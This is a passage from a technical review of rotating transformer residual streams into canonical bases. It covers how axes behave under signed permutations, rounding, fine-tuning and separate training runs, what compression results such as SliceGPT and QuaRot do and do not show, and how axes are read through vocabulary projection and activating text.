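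A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to describe the stream as a sum of learned directions, with only a few active at a time. Its encoder reads the stream and its decoder writes a reconstruction, so the usual rules apply: W_enc becomes W_enc Q, W_dec becomes QᵀW_dec, and the decoder's bias becomes Qᵀb_dec. Sweeney proves that, for signed permutations, these changes preserve the feature activations and the reconstruction error. The proof uses only the matrix's orthogonality, so it also holds for a dense Q. However, the conversion from LayerNorm removes the stream's all-ones component, so an autoencoder that uses that component will give different results.

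Sweeney measured how mistakes in converting an adapter affect accuracy, using an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The model's accuracy was 0.945 with the adapter and 0.525 without it. After a signed permutation of the model, the correctly converted adapter scored 0.944. Leaving the adapter unchanged gave 0.622, and reordering its coordinates without flipping their signs gave 0.523, no better than using no adapter. The model runs without an error message in all these cases.

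The damage can be worse with autoencoders. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* moved them between separately trained copies of Pythia-70m and found negative explained variance without a rotation, so the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average. A rotation estimated from activations raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. Within a single rotated model, Q is known exactly and does not need to be estimated.

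A dense rotation turns a list of individual coordinates into a list of directions. For example, setting stored coordinate 138 to zero is equivalent to multiplying the rotated model's stream by I − qqᵀ, where q is the 138th row of Q written as a column. This removes the direction q and generally changes every new coordinate. Sweeney proves that only signed permutations turn every edit of k coordinates into another edit of k coordinates. Comparing published results about particular dimensions with the new axes therefore requires converting those dimensions into directions first.

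## Whether the same axes come back: signs, ties, fine-tuning and new training runs

Interpreting an axis takes effort, and the interpretation is more useful if the same axis comes back when the weights change. A canonical rule undoes any rotation of one fixed set of weights, but it can still give different axes after rounding, fine-tuning or a new training run. How much the axes differ depends on the size of the change and the gaps between the singular values.

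### Signs and exact ties

The signs of singular directions are arbitrary, because replacing uᵢ and vᵢ with −uᵢ and −vᵢ leaves the term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ the same. If positive values of a coordinate correlate with French text, negative values may do so instead when someone repeats the decomposition with different software.

A sign convention fixes the sign of each axis for one matrix, but a small change in the weights can flip it. Suppose the convention makes the entry of uᵢ with the largest absolute value positive, and uᵢ is (0.71, −0.70). If fine-tuning changes this to (0.70, −0.71), the convention flips it to (−0.70, 0.71). When comparing models, it is safer to use the absolute value of the cosine or correlation.

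Sweeney scrambled three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a known signed permutation, then tried to match the old coordinates to the new ones by their activations. Matching by the most positive correlation recovered about half of the pairs, while matching by the largest absolute correlation recovered all of them. A flipped coordinate has a correlation of −1 with its true partner, so a search for positive correlations misses that match.

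Equal singular values create a larger ambiguity. If σ₁ = σ₂ = σ, the first two terms add up to σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ). Rotating u₁ and u₂ by any angle within their plane, and v₁ and v₂ by the same angle within theirs, gives the same sum. With k equal values, applying the same k-by-k orthogonal matrix to both sets of directions also leaves the sum unchanged. Trained weights almost never contain exact ties, except among the directions that a matrix maps to zero. Near-ties cause a similar problem.

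### How far a small change can turn an axis

The singular directions of diag(1.01, 1) are the two coordinate axes. Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries gives

[[1.01, 0.01], [0.01, 1]]

For a symmetric matrix [[a, b], [b, c]] with a > c, the leading axis lies at an angle θ from the first coordinate axis, where tan 2θ = 2b/(a − c). Here tan 2θ = 2, so the axes have turned by about 32°. The same change to diag(2, 1) gives tan 2θ = 0.02 and turns the axes by 0.6°. The rotation depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between the singular values, and that gap is 100 times wider in the second matrix.

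The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 turns this into a general bound: the sine of the angle is at most proportional to the size of the change divided by the gap. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that is easy to apply. If a symmetric matrix has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and someone adds a symmetric matrix E to it, the j-th axis turns by an angle θⱼ with

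sin θⱼ ≤ 2‖E‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁),

where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E. (For the first and last axes, only the one existing gap counts.) For diag(2, 1) the bound is 0.02, or about 1.1°, twice the true angle. For diag(1.01, 1) it is 2, which is no restriction at all, since a sine never exceeds 1.

This version applies directly to Gram matrices. Wedin extended the theorem to singular vectors in 1972, and the corresponding bound from 2014 for a matrix A that becomes A + E is

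sin θⱼ ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖ / min(σⱼ₋₁² − σⱼ², σⱼ² − σⱼ₊₁²).

The denominator uses squared singular values, so the same gap gives a weaker bound when the singular values are small. A gap of 0.1 contributes 1.99 to the denominator if it is between 10 and 9.9, but 0.19 if it is between 1 and 0.9.

Large matrices have many small gaps between neighboring singular values. If a matrix has 4,096 singular values between 0 and σ₁, the average gap is at most 0.024% of σ₁. Rounding to bfloat16 changes a typical weight by about 0.15%, and for a matrix of random numbers this makes ‖E‖ about 0.15% of σ₁. That is several times the average gap, so the bound guarantees nothing for a typical axis.

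Rounding probably turns the axes much less than the worst case allows, because rounding errors are mostly unrelated to the matrix's own directions. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) proves a bound that works well for such uncorrelated changes when the gap is only moderate. A rough calculation for a random 16,384-by-4,096 matrix suggests that bfloat16 rounding turns a typical axis by a few degrees. The effect of fine-tuning is harder to predict, because its changes can be closely related to the existing directions.

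In 2022, a reader questioned the singular directions that Millidge and Black had found in attention heads, because their plot seemed to show an OV matrix whose singular values were nearly all about 10 or about 0. With such near-ties, only the subspaces that the head reads and writes would be well defined, and the individual directions within them would be largely arbitrary.

The authors replied that the plot was misleading. A head of width 64 has at most 64 nonzero singular values, and the drop after the 64th dominated the logarithmic scale. In a corrected plot, the values declined roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none were so close together that the authors expected instability.

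A spectrum that declines exponentially isn't flat, but the gaps between its smallest values can still be small. If 64 values fall from 10 to 0.6 at a constant rate, each is about 4% smaller than the one before. The first gap is about 0.44 and the last about 0.03. A change with ‖E‖ = 0.05 is small compared with the first gap but larger than the last, so the leading directions could be stable while the trailing ones are not.

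### When to interpret a subspace instead

Several axes with similar singular values can be unstable individually but stable as a group. For the subspace spanned by axes r to s of a symmetric matrix, Yu, Wang and Samworth prove that

‖sin Θ‖ ≤ 2√k‖E‖ / min(λᵣ₋₁ − λᵣ, λₛ − λₛ₊₁),

where k is the number of axes and the left side is the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the angles between the old and new subspaces. Only the gaps at the two ends of the group matter.

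Suppose the eigenvalues are 5, 2.01, 2 and 0.5, and ‖E‖ is 0.01. The middle two axes can turn by 32° or more within their plane, but the plane tilts by at most about 1.1°. One could reasonably interpret the first axis, the last axis and the plane, but not the two axes within it.

You can test a model's axes by changing its weights in a way the axes should survive, such as by rounding them or adding the difference between two checkpoints, then recomputing the axes to see which ones move. Where axes mix, you can interpret only the subspace between two wide gaps in the spectrum, using quantities that don't depend on the choice of axes inside it. For example, if the columns of V span the subspace, rotating the axes within it changes the coordinate v₁ᵀh but not the length of Vᵀh.

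A second weight matrix can sometimes pick out axes within such a subspace, but their stability is limited by the size of the gaps in that matrix's spectrum.

### What fine-tuning does to the axes

Comparing singular directions before and after fine-tuning makes sense only if both models still use the same stored coordinates. Sweeney tested this by running pairs of related models on the same text and matching their coordinates by absolute correlation. In the test of Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics-trained descendant, 96.2% of coordinates matched the coordinate with the same number. The figure was 100% between the base and instruction-tuned versions of several models, including Llama-3.2-1B.

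A coordinate can keep its number even when its values change considerably. In the mathematics comparison, the median absolute correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30. The matches could still identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept 100% of its coordinates when matched against its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 91.5% for the closest other relative and 0.2% for the separately pretrained Qwen2-1.5B.

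The leading singular directions often survive fine-tuning as well. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared about 30 vision and language models before and after fine-tuning. The strongest directions stayed closely aligned, while weaker directions and those in deeper layers moved more. Putting the pretrained singular vectors back into fine-tuned BERT models, while keeping the fine-tuned singular values, hardly changed performance. Using random vectors instead clearly reduced it.

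Yu and colleagues argue that this stability comes from useful structure learned in pretraining. As evidence, they fine-tuned image models on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled pictures, with either the true labels or random ones. The singular directions changed much faster with random labels. But they also found that stability depended mainly on the size of the update relative to the pretrained weights, as the perturbation bound predicts. Random labels may require larger updates because the model has to memorize arbitrary answers. Comparing updates of equal size would show whether the labels have an effect apart from update size.

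Some large updates also left the directions stable, because they mostly strengthened existing ones. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA adapters often introduce "intruder dimensions", strong singular directions with a low cosine similarity to every pretrained direction. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared among the ten strongest directions of the weight matrices for adapters of rank up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them.

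An intruder can change the numbering of axes that have barely moved. If it ranks second, the old second axis becomes the third, the old third becomes the fourth, and so on. Comparing only axes of equal rank would then make nearly all of them appear to have changed. Shuttleworth and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing every old axis with every new one.

In contrast, *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports that the top singular directions became nearly orthogonal to their pretrained counterparts, while the lower ones stayed aligned. The paper pairs directions by rank, which may help explain the conflict, because two strong axes that swapped places would each appear to have turned by 90°. The directions could also have really rotated, and cosines between equal ranks can't distinguish rotation from a swap.

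*VeFA* (2025) raises the separate objection that reordering neurons can change the cosines between singular directions without changing what the network computes. Reordering affects the directions on the neuron side of an MLP matrix, but not the axes that W_in gives in the residual stream.

The simplest way to keep axes comparable after fine-tuning is to reuse the parent's Q, although it won't exactly match the new singular directions. An experiment by Sweeney supports leaving the coordinates of related models unchanged. A sparse autoencoder trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B had a relative error of 0.30 on new text from that model, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average. When the same autoencoder was applied to the related mathematics model, the error was 0.67 in the inherited coordinates and 1.12 after a rotation fitted to align the two models.

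### Separately pretrained models

The inherited coordinates don't help when two models come from separate pretraining runs. Sweeney compared the residual streams of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, fitting each kind of map on 70,656 tokens and testing it on another 70,656. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative R² means the map does worse than always predicting the average.

| Map between the two models | R² on new text |
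|---|---|
| Same coordinate numbers | −0.97 |
| Best permutation | −0.74 |
| Best signed permutation | −0.72 |
| Best rotation | 0.15 |
| Linear map fitted by ridge regression | 0.47 |

No reordering of the coordinates works for the whole stream. Sweeney then looked for individual coordinates that matched the same partner, with the same sign, on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and computer code. Across three pairs of models, between 0.5% and 3.1% of coordinates passed. The highest share was 28 of 896, for the 0.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5.

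These few matches seem to be real. Ten of those 28 pairs have opposite signs, and for these Sweeney pushed one coordinate up in the first model and its partner down in the second. The resulting changes in the logits had an average correlation of 0.185, compared with −0.010 when both coordinates were pushed up. The correlation is weak, but it was higher with opposite pushes in all ten pairs.

These comparisons depend on how much text is used for the fit. For the two related Qwen2.5 models, a fit on 39 tokens agreed with the largest fit on only 5.7% of coordinates, while a fit on 27,044 tokens agreed on 93.6%. Fitting always assigns every coordinate some partner, so the match must be tested on text not used in the fit.

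Sweeney proves that the functions two models compute are not enough to determine a map between their coordinates, however much text is used to compare them. Suppose a procedure finds such a map using only what the models compute. If someone relabels the second model's coordinates by H without changing its output, the procedure must return the same map as before. But a correct map must change by H⁻¹, so the procedure can be correct in both cases only if H is the identity.

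A canonical basis avoids the contradiction by using the weights. If the rule gives Q₁ for one model and Q₂ for the other, then Q₁Q₂ᵀ converts the second model's coordinates into the first's. Rotating the second model by R changes Q₂ to RᵀQ₂, so the map becomes Q₁Q₂ᵀR, and the extra R undoes the rotation. The rule always gives a map, but the axes it pairs may not have the same role in both models.

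### Do training runs differ by a random rotation?

Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 differ in more than their random starting points, so their mismatch doesn't isolate the effect of a new run. The nine Pythia-70m runs that McCann compares in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* are a better test, because they share an architecture and have different random seeds. For two runs, let the columns of H₁ and H₂ be their residual streams on the same tokens, with the average subtracted. McCann looks for the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes

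‖H₁ − RH₂‖.

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. If H₁H₂ᵀ = UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.

McCann fitted R between one run and each of the other eight at seven places in the model, which gives 56 matrices. If the stored coordinates matched, R would be close to the identity. Its squared distance from the identity is

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2tr(R),

and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance should be about √1024 = 32. The measured average was 31.99. The eigenvalues of R also had the distribution expected of a uniformly random rotation.

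Neither result shows that R is random, because a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, and the last one to the front, is exactly 32 from the identity and also has evenly spread eigenvalues. The distance from R to the nearest permutation is more informative. It was 29.6, as expected for a random matrix, whereas even a signed permutation with half its signs flipped would have given about 22.6. The stored axes of these runs therefore don't correspond one to one, even after reordering and sign changes.

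It is less clear whether the runs are otherwise the same. The fitted rotations let an autoencoder from one run reconstruct another run's stream well, but good reconstruction is a weak test of shared features. In a small model that McCann trained to track nested brackets, an autoencoder explained 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the stream. A rotation could therefore improve reconstruction largely by matching the overall shape of the two sets of activations.

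Comparing when individual autoencoder features activate is a stricter test. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between runs rose from 0.01–0.08 before the rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it, and 15–51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, with both results depending on where in the model they were measured. The rotation recovers a good deal of common structure, but much of the difference between runs remains.

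The results for weights are more discouraging for a canonical basis. In the bracket model, McCann searched for the rotation, head order, neuron order and other allowed changes that would make the weights of two runs agree. The largest mean squared difference in any weight matrix stayed at 0.26–0.30, far above the preset target of 0.001. If the weights differ by more than a rotation, we shouldn't expect a rule that uses them to return matching axes. However, the search may have missed a better alignment, and the model had only about 104,000 parameters.

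The method has other limits. It fits a separate rotation at each place in the model, but the symmetry of the residual stream requires the same rotation everywhere. Directions in which the stream hardly varies have little influence on the fit, so noise may determine part of R. The largest models tested had 70 million parameters, so the result may not hold for current language models.

The coordinate system also changes during pretraining. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run, the fitted rotation in the middle of the model was a distance of 16.8 from the identity, about half the distance between separate runs. This is a single pair of checkpoints, but it suggests that the stability seen in fine-tuned models doesn't extend back to early pretraining.

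### A test without fitted alignment

Each model's weights alone should determine the axes of its canonical basis. The decisive test is therefore to canonicalize two independently trained models separately and compare their axes directly, without fitting a rotation between them, because a fitted rotation shows only how similar the models can be made to look.

1. Choose two models with the same architecture, training data and tokenizer but different random seeds. Fix the rule for the axes, their order and their signs before looking at the results.
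2. Prepare each model and compute Q₁ and Q₂ from its own weights.
3. Run both models on the same text and record Q₁ᵀh₁ and Q₂ᵀh₂ for every token.
4. Correlate coordinate 1 with coordinate 1, coordinate 2 with coordinate 2 and so on, without fitting anything. Where singular values nearly tie, compare the subspaces instead.
5. Repeat the comparison with a random rotation in place of Q₂. A few directions with large variance can make even random axes correlate, so zero is the wrong baseline.

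The procedure can be checked on a randomly rotated copy of the first model. The copy's canonical coordinates should correlate perfectly with the original's, except where there are ties. If they don't, the code or the rule is wrong.

Axes from the unembedding allow a simpler comparison that needs no text. Once W_U is folded and centred, rotating the residual stream does not change the columns of U, which hold each axis's token scores. Two models with the same tokenizer share a token list, so one can compare their columns directly using |uᵢᵀuᵢ′|. With 50,000 tokens, two random directions would typically give about 0.004.

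If axes of the same rank don't match, searching other ranks may find matches, since two singular values may have swapped places. Matches found this way are weaker evidence, because each axis has hundreds of possible partners. The search should use one set of text and the final comparison another.

Nobody appears to have published this test for a canonical basis of the residual stream. The abstract of *The Hidden Geometry of Transformer Weights* describes an exploration of one transformer and mentions no second training run. Sweeney and McCann map between separately trained models, but they fit the maps to activations. Yu and colleagues compare weights, but only between a pretrained model and models derived from it. The nine Pythia-70m runs are public, so the unembedding version of the test would take little more than nine singular value decompositions.

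## What a lossless rotation and successful compression do and do not show

The abstract of *The Hidden Geometry of Transformer Weights* claims that its canonical-basis realignment is lossless and that a "dedicated knowledge structure" maps the entire model to axes. It also claims that the realigned model allows twofold "geometric compression" without calibration data (sample text run through the model). The abstract doesn't name the model, explain what makes the compression geometric, or give any measure of how well the compressed model works.

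The realignment may well be lossless, but so is every allowed rotation, including a random one, so losslessness is no reason to prefer the realignment's axes. Mapping the whole model to these axes is no reason either, because any single rotation Q applied throughout the model also maps the whole model to a set of axes.

Compression is a better test because most rotations don't make a model easier to compress. If deleting the last quarter of the coordinates does little harm in one basis but ruins the model in another, the first basis has captured something about the model, though this alone doesn't show what.

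### Why dropping the last axes can be cheap

The singular value decomposition lists a matrix's read-scale-write terms from strongest to weakest. Let A_r be the matrix that keeps only the first r terms, and let ‖·‖² add up the squared entries. Then

‖A − A_r‖² = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

No matrix of rank r is closer to A than the one built from the r largest terms of A's singular value decomposition. This is the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) uses to introduce this kind of compression. A d-by-d matrix has d² entries and the two factors of its rank-r approximation have 2rd in total, so halving the storage means keeping only a quarter of the terms.

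The matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] from the worked example has singular values 3 and 1. Dropping the weaker term leaves [[1.5, 1.5], [1.5, 1.5]] and removes 1 of the total squared size of 10. For h = (3, 1), the output changes from (7, 5) to (6, 6), which is a modest error. For h = (1, −1), it changes from (1, −1) to (0, 0), so nothing is left. The general formula is

‖(A − A_r)h‖² = σ²ᵣ₊₁(vᵣ₊₁ᵀh)² + σ²ᵣ₊₂(vᵣ₊₂ᵀh)² + …

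A direction that the matrix stretches only weakly can matter a lot if the stream often has a large component along it. Xu (2026) makes the same distinction between weight error and output error in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*. The SVD-LLM method accounts for this difference by collecting inputs X from sample text, finding a matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, and decomposing AS instead of A. The output error from dropping the i-th term is then exactly σᵢ, the i-th singular value of AS.

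Deleting coordinates of the residual stream affects many matrices at once. Let the columns of U be the k axes to delete, and let x be the normalized stream, which loses UUᵀx. If C is the average of xxᵀ over the sample text, the average squared length lost is tr(UᵀCU), which Thrash and colleagues give as the quantity that SliceGPT minimizes. Now let G be the sum of the Gram matrices AᵀA of the matrices that read x. Leaving aside the effect on normalization, the average squared change in their outputs is

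tr(UᵀCU · UᵀGU).

If C is the identity, this becomes tr(UᵀGU), and the best axes to delete are the eigenvectors of G with the smallest eigenvalues. Choosing axes from weights alone therefore means assuming that the stream extends equally in every direction, which is not true of a trained model. Choosing them from activations alone relies on a different false assumption, that the layers respond equally to every direction.

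Some concentration also appears without any training. In a random MLP read matrix with 4d rows and d columns, the standard formula for large random matrices implies that the quarter of the axes with the smallest singular values accounts for only about 11% of the sum of squared singular values. A falling spectrum is therefore a sign of learned structure only if it falls faster than the spectrum of a random matrix of the same shape.

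### SliceGPT and its successors

SliceGPT rotates each block into the principal axes of its activations and deletes the axes with the smallest eigenvalues. This removes columns from the read matrices, rows from the write matrices, and both from the extra matrices on the skip connections. SliceGPT processes the blocks in order, so each new set of axes reflects the changes already made to earlier blocks.

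With 25% slicing and no further training, OPT 66B kept 99% of its average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks, Llama-2 70B kept 96% and the much smaller Phi-2 kept 87%. A short round of fine-tuning raised Llama-2 70B to 99% and Phi-2 to 90%. Ashkboos and colleagues also planned to compare SliceGPT with deleting the rows or columns of smallest norm without rotating first, but they dropped this baseline because perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. The principal axes are therefore far better suited to deletion than the stored axes.

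"25% slicing" removes 25% of the coordinates, not 25% of the parameters. Llama-2 7B has about 6.7 billion parameters. Cutting its width by a quarter leaves 5.1 billion, but the skip connections then add about 0.6 billion, so the net reduction is 16%. *ProcrustesGPT* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2025) reports the same figure for SliceGPT on this model.

Newer models lose more. Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *IrekoGPT*, measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of encyclopedia articles, after deleting 25% of the coordinates:

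| Model | Intact | SliceGPT | One rotated model, cut when run | IrekoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 7.50 | 8.62 | 7.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.24 | 13.73 | 18.69 | 14.19 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.75 | 19.13 | 20.32 | 17.77 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.71 | 21.53 | 24.43 | 24.06 |

SliceGPT needs a separate model for each width. Moriello and colleagues instead keep every rotated coordinate and let the user choose a width when running the model, which works because the axes are ordered by importance. IrekoGPT improves on this by computing the axes from activations at several widths and adjusting the value matrices to compensate for the missing coordinates. Rotation alone was almost lossless, raising Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity from 6.24 to 6.25, but deleting a quarter of the rotated coordinates raised it to 18.69.

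Thrash and colleagues choose better axes by accounting for how sensitive the model's final output is to each direction. Their objective has the same form as the product above, but replaces G with a matrix H that measures this sensitivity. When they varied the direction of the activation error while keeping its size fixed, errors in the directions that H marked as sensitive generally changed the output more. With 30% of the coordinates deleted, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a perplexity of 30.14 using their axes and 57.17 using SliceGPT, compared with 11.76 for the intact model.

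These averages can hide larger losses in particular skills. When Thrash and colleagues sliced 25% from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SliceGPT, its average on common-sense benchmarks fell from 68.5% to 58.0%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 85.3% to 63.3%. With their own method, the scores were 59.0% and 65.8%.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the rotation. Ning and Rangaraju (2025), in *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance*, pruned an image-recognition network by activation size, once in its stored coordinates and once after rotating it to its principal axes. They could remove roughly 30% of the parameters without serious damage in the stored coordinates, and roughly 70% after the rotation. To make the rotation possible, they had to replace the network's nonlinear functions, which lowered accuracy by 4.52% before any pruning.

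### Compressing from the weights alone

All these methods need sample text or images to choose the axes, so the preprint is interesting because it claims to need neither. ProcrustesGPT gives some idea of how hard it is to avoid sample data. It rotates each layer so that a compact type of matrix can approximate its weights, and Grishina and colleagues report results for two ways of measuring the error. One compares the weights directly, but still uses token counts from sample text to weight the embedding and unembedding. The other compares the outputs that the weights produce on the text.

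| Model | Intact | Fitted to weights | Fitted to outputs | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 12.47 | 78.97 | 13.95 | 15.6% |
| OPT 13B | 10.13 | 15.38 | 10.67 | 15.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 5.47 | 11.98 | 6.54 | 15.0% |

The figures are perplexities for the version built from sums of Kronecker products, which combine small matrices into a large one. Fitting to the weights gave much worse perplexity at the same compression, as expected from the formula for the output error.

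Compression without data can still work reasonably well. *LILA* (Behera, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) deletes MLP neurons according to how much each one affects the singular values of a matrix derived from W_in. The intact Llama-2 7B scored 69.0% on five benchmarks. With a quarter of the neurons and 16% of all parameters removed, the two data-free versions scored 57.8% and 57.2%. SliceGPT scored 55.5% with WikiText-2 as its sample text and 60.9% with Alpaca.

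LILA compresses a model without data and without rotating anything. Its rule for removing neurons starts from the absolute values of the entries of W_in, or from their positive and negative parts taken separately. Rotating the residual stream changes these values, so the rule isn't canonical and could remove different neurons from two equivalent copies of a model. Data-free compression therefore doesn't require canonical axes, let alone meaningful ones.

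None of these results comes close to a twofold reduction in parameters with little loss in performance. Halving the parameters without sample text while keeping the model's performance would be a striking compression result, but judging whether the preprint achieves this would require the model's perplexity before and after compression. "Twofold" could also refer to bits per weight, which would be much easier to achieve.

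### A useful rotation with meaningless axes

QuaRot, which Ashkboos and colleagues designed for quantization, shows why. Outliers can cause large errors in quantization. In the earlier example of a 1,600-dimensional stream with one value of 40, suppose that the other values are around 1 and that each coordinate must fit into 4 bits. With whole-number levels from −7 to 7, the step between levels has to be 40/7, or about 5.7, so every value smaller than about 2.9 rounds to zero and almost all the information is lost.

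After a rotation spreads the outlier evenly, the largest value is around 4 and the step is around 0.6, which is fine enough to preserve much of the rest. QuaRot does this with a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have magnitude 1/√d, with signs set by a fixed pattern combined with random flips. Each new axis mixes all the old ones equally, and another set of flips would give different axes that should work about as well.

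With QuaRot, Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy on standard benchmarks when its weights and activations were stored in 4 bits, and its perplexity rose by at most 0.47. QuaRot also applies some rotations inside the layers while the model runs. At 6 and 8 bits, Ashkboos and colleagues found no loss with simple rounding and no calibration data. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage, so QuaRot already achieves a lossless rotation followed by twofold compression, using axes that nobody would try to interpret.

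SliceGPT and QuaRot use the same rotational freedom in opposite ways. SliceGPT concentrates the stream's energy (its squared length) in as few coordinates as possible so that it can delete the rest. QuaRot spreads the energy evenly so that no coordinate needs an unusually wide range. Both help compress models, so usefulness for compression can't be a general sign that axes have meaning.

### What compression can establish

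Deleting coordinates successfully does show that much of the stream's energy, or much of what the model does with it, lies in a smaller subspace. It doesn't show that the axes within that subspace are the right ones. Let the columns of V be the axes that survive, and replace V with VR for any rotation R of that smaller size. The projection onto the subspace stays the same, because

VR(VR)ᵀ = VRRᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ.

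If SliceGPT keeps 3,072 of 4,096 coordinates, applying a random rotation to those 3,072 would leave the model's outputs, and therefore its perplexity, unchanged. Testing several widths, as Moriello and colleagues do, divides the axes into more groups. Even a test at every width would rank the axes only by how much worse the model performs without them.

Ranking directions by energy can give a very different order from ranking them by meaning. Suppose a concept appears in one token out of 10,000 and moves the stream by 10 along its own direction. Its average energy is 100/10,000 = 0.01. A direction with a constant value of 0.2 on every token has an average energy of 0.04, even though it does not help distinguish one token from another. A method that ranks by energy deletes the concept before the constant direction, and average perplexity may barely change.

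Compression is evidence for weight-based axes only if they are compared with other axes at equal compression. To do this, one would take a single model, fold its gains, and make several rotated copies: one with axes from the weights, one with principal axes from activations, and several with random axes. Each copy should use one Q throughout. One would then delete the same number of coordinates from each copy and measure how far its next-token probabilities move from the original model's, on text not used to choose the axes.

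Random axes are the baseline. Deleting k of d random coordinates discards k/d of the energy on average, or 25% for a 25% cut. If the weight-based axes preserved the model's predictions no better than random axes, their ordering would contain no useful information about which directions the model needs. If they did as well as the activation-based axes, the weights alone would be enough to find the important subspace, which would support the preprint's claim about calibration data.

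## Reading the axes as words and concepts

An axis computed from the weights has no label. To find one, researchers mainly either translate the axis into tokens from the model's vocabulary or collect the text on which its coordinate is largest. A person or another language model then looks for a theme in the resulting tokens or text. The share of axes that count as interpretable therefore depends on the method, the judge and the threshold.

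### From an axis to a list of words

Vocabulary projection uses the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token.

1. Fold the final gains into W_U and multiply it by the axis q. The result, W_U q, has one score per token.
2. Sort the tokens by score.
3. Read the tokens at the top and the bottom of the list, usually 50 or fewer at each end.

Ignoring the final normalization, a token's score is how much its logit rises when the stream moves one unit along q. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the rows of W_U are (3, 1) for "fire", (−2, −1) for "ice" and (0, 2) for "the". Their scores on the axis (0.8, 0.6) are 3.0, −2.2 and 1.2. Moving the stream along this axis favours "fire" over "ice", and moving it the other way favours "ice" over "fire".

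The columns of W_U Q are the projections of the rotated model's d axes, so no further calculation is needed. Centring W_U doesn't change the token ranking, but folding in the gains can.

Both ends of the list matter because a coordinate can be positive or negative. If a component's input projects negatively onto the read direction vᵢ, the component writes along −uᵢ and raises the tokens at the bottom of uᵢ's list. The sign of a singular direction is also arbitrary, so someone who reads only the top of the list may miss the clearer end. In one attention head of GPT-2 medium, Millidge and Black found tokens about fire at one end of an axis and ice at the other. More often, the two ends covered different aspects of the same broad subject.

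### Why the lists work best in late layers

The unembedding matrix W_U describes only the direct path from a vector to the logits. A vector written in the last layer takes almost exactly that path, but one written in an early layer first passes through many other components, which can transform or cancel it.

In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) measured how well the vocabulary projection of a write direction predicts its effect on the logits in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. They split each write matrix into blocks of columns, took the leading write directions of every block, and pushed the residual stream along them. Then they compared the change in the logits with the vocabulary projection. For the MLP matrices, the rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, 0.35 to 0.69 in the seven layers before the last, and 0.91 in the last.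 For the attention matrices, it ranged from 0 to 0.53 in the first six layers and reached 0.75 in the last. An early MLP axis can therefore have a coherent word list that is almost useless for predicting its effect on the output.

These correlations are more informative than the paper's headline result, that all 182 matrices passed its tests. The steering test required a correlation of only 0.05, or a similarly small overlap between the top tokens, and Manvi and Tajreen waived it for the first six layers. They also assigned no labels, and they note that their other measure, the share of a component's output that lies along an axis, does not measure human meaning.

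Projecting a read direction through W_U lists the tokens whose output vectors resemble what the component responds to. In early layers, the residual stream is still close to the token embeddings, so projecting through the embedding matrix W_E may work better. Some models use the same matrix for W_E and W_U. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) give this sharing as their reason for testing weights from as early as layer 4 in Gemma-2-2B, while their main tests of projected weights in Llama-3.1-8B used layers 18 and 22.

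### Reading an axis from the text that activates it

The alternative is to run the model on a large body of text and record the coordinate qᵀx for every token, where x is the normalized stream. The passages with the largest positive and negative values then replace the word list. This works at any depth, because it uses the stream as it is at that layer.

Activating text suits read directions because it shows what makes a coordinate large, while vocabulary projection suits write directions because it shows the coordinate's direct effect on the output. A search for activating text can't find a concept that is missing from the text searched, and the top passages show only the extremes. An axis that responds most strongly to Christmas might also respond moderately to many unrelated things.

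Avrahamy and colleagues found signs of this weakness in descriptions of individual neurons. A language model chose their weight-based descriptions over those from an elaborate activation-based method in 63–69% of comparisons on inputs ranked 100th to 500th by activation. On the inputs with the highest activations, the weight-based descriptions roughly tied with those from a simpler method that combined activating text with vocabulary projection.

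### The first counts, in GPT-2

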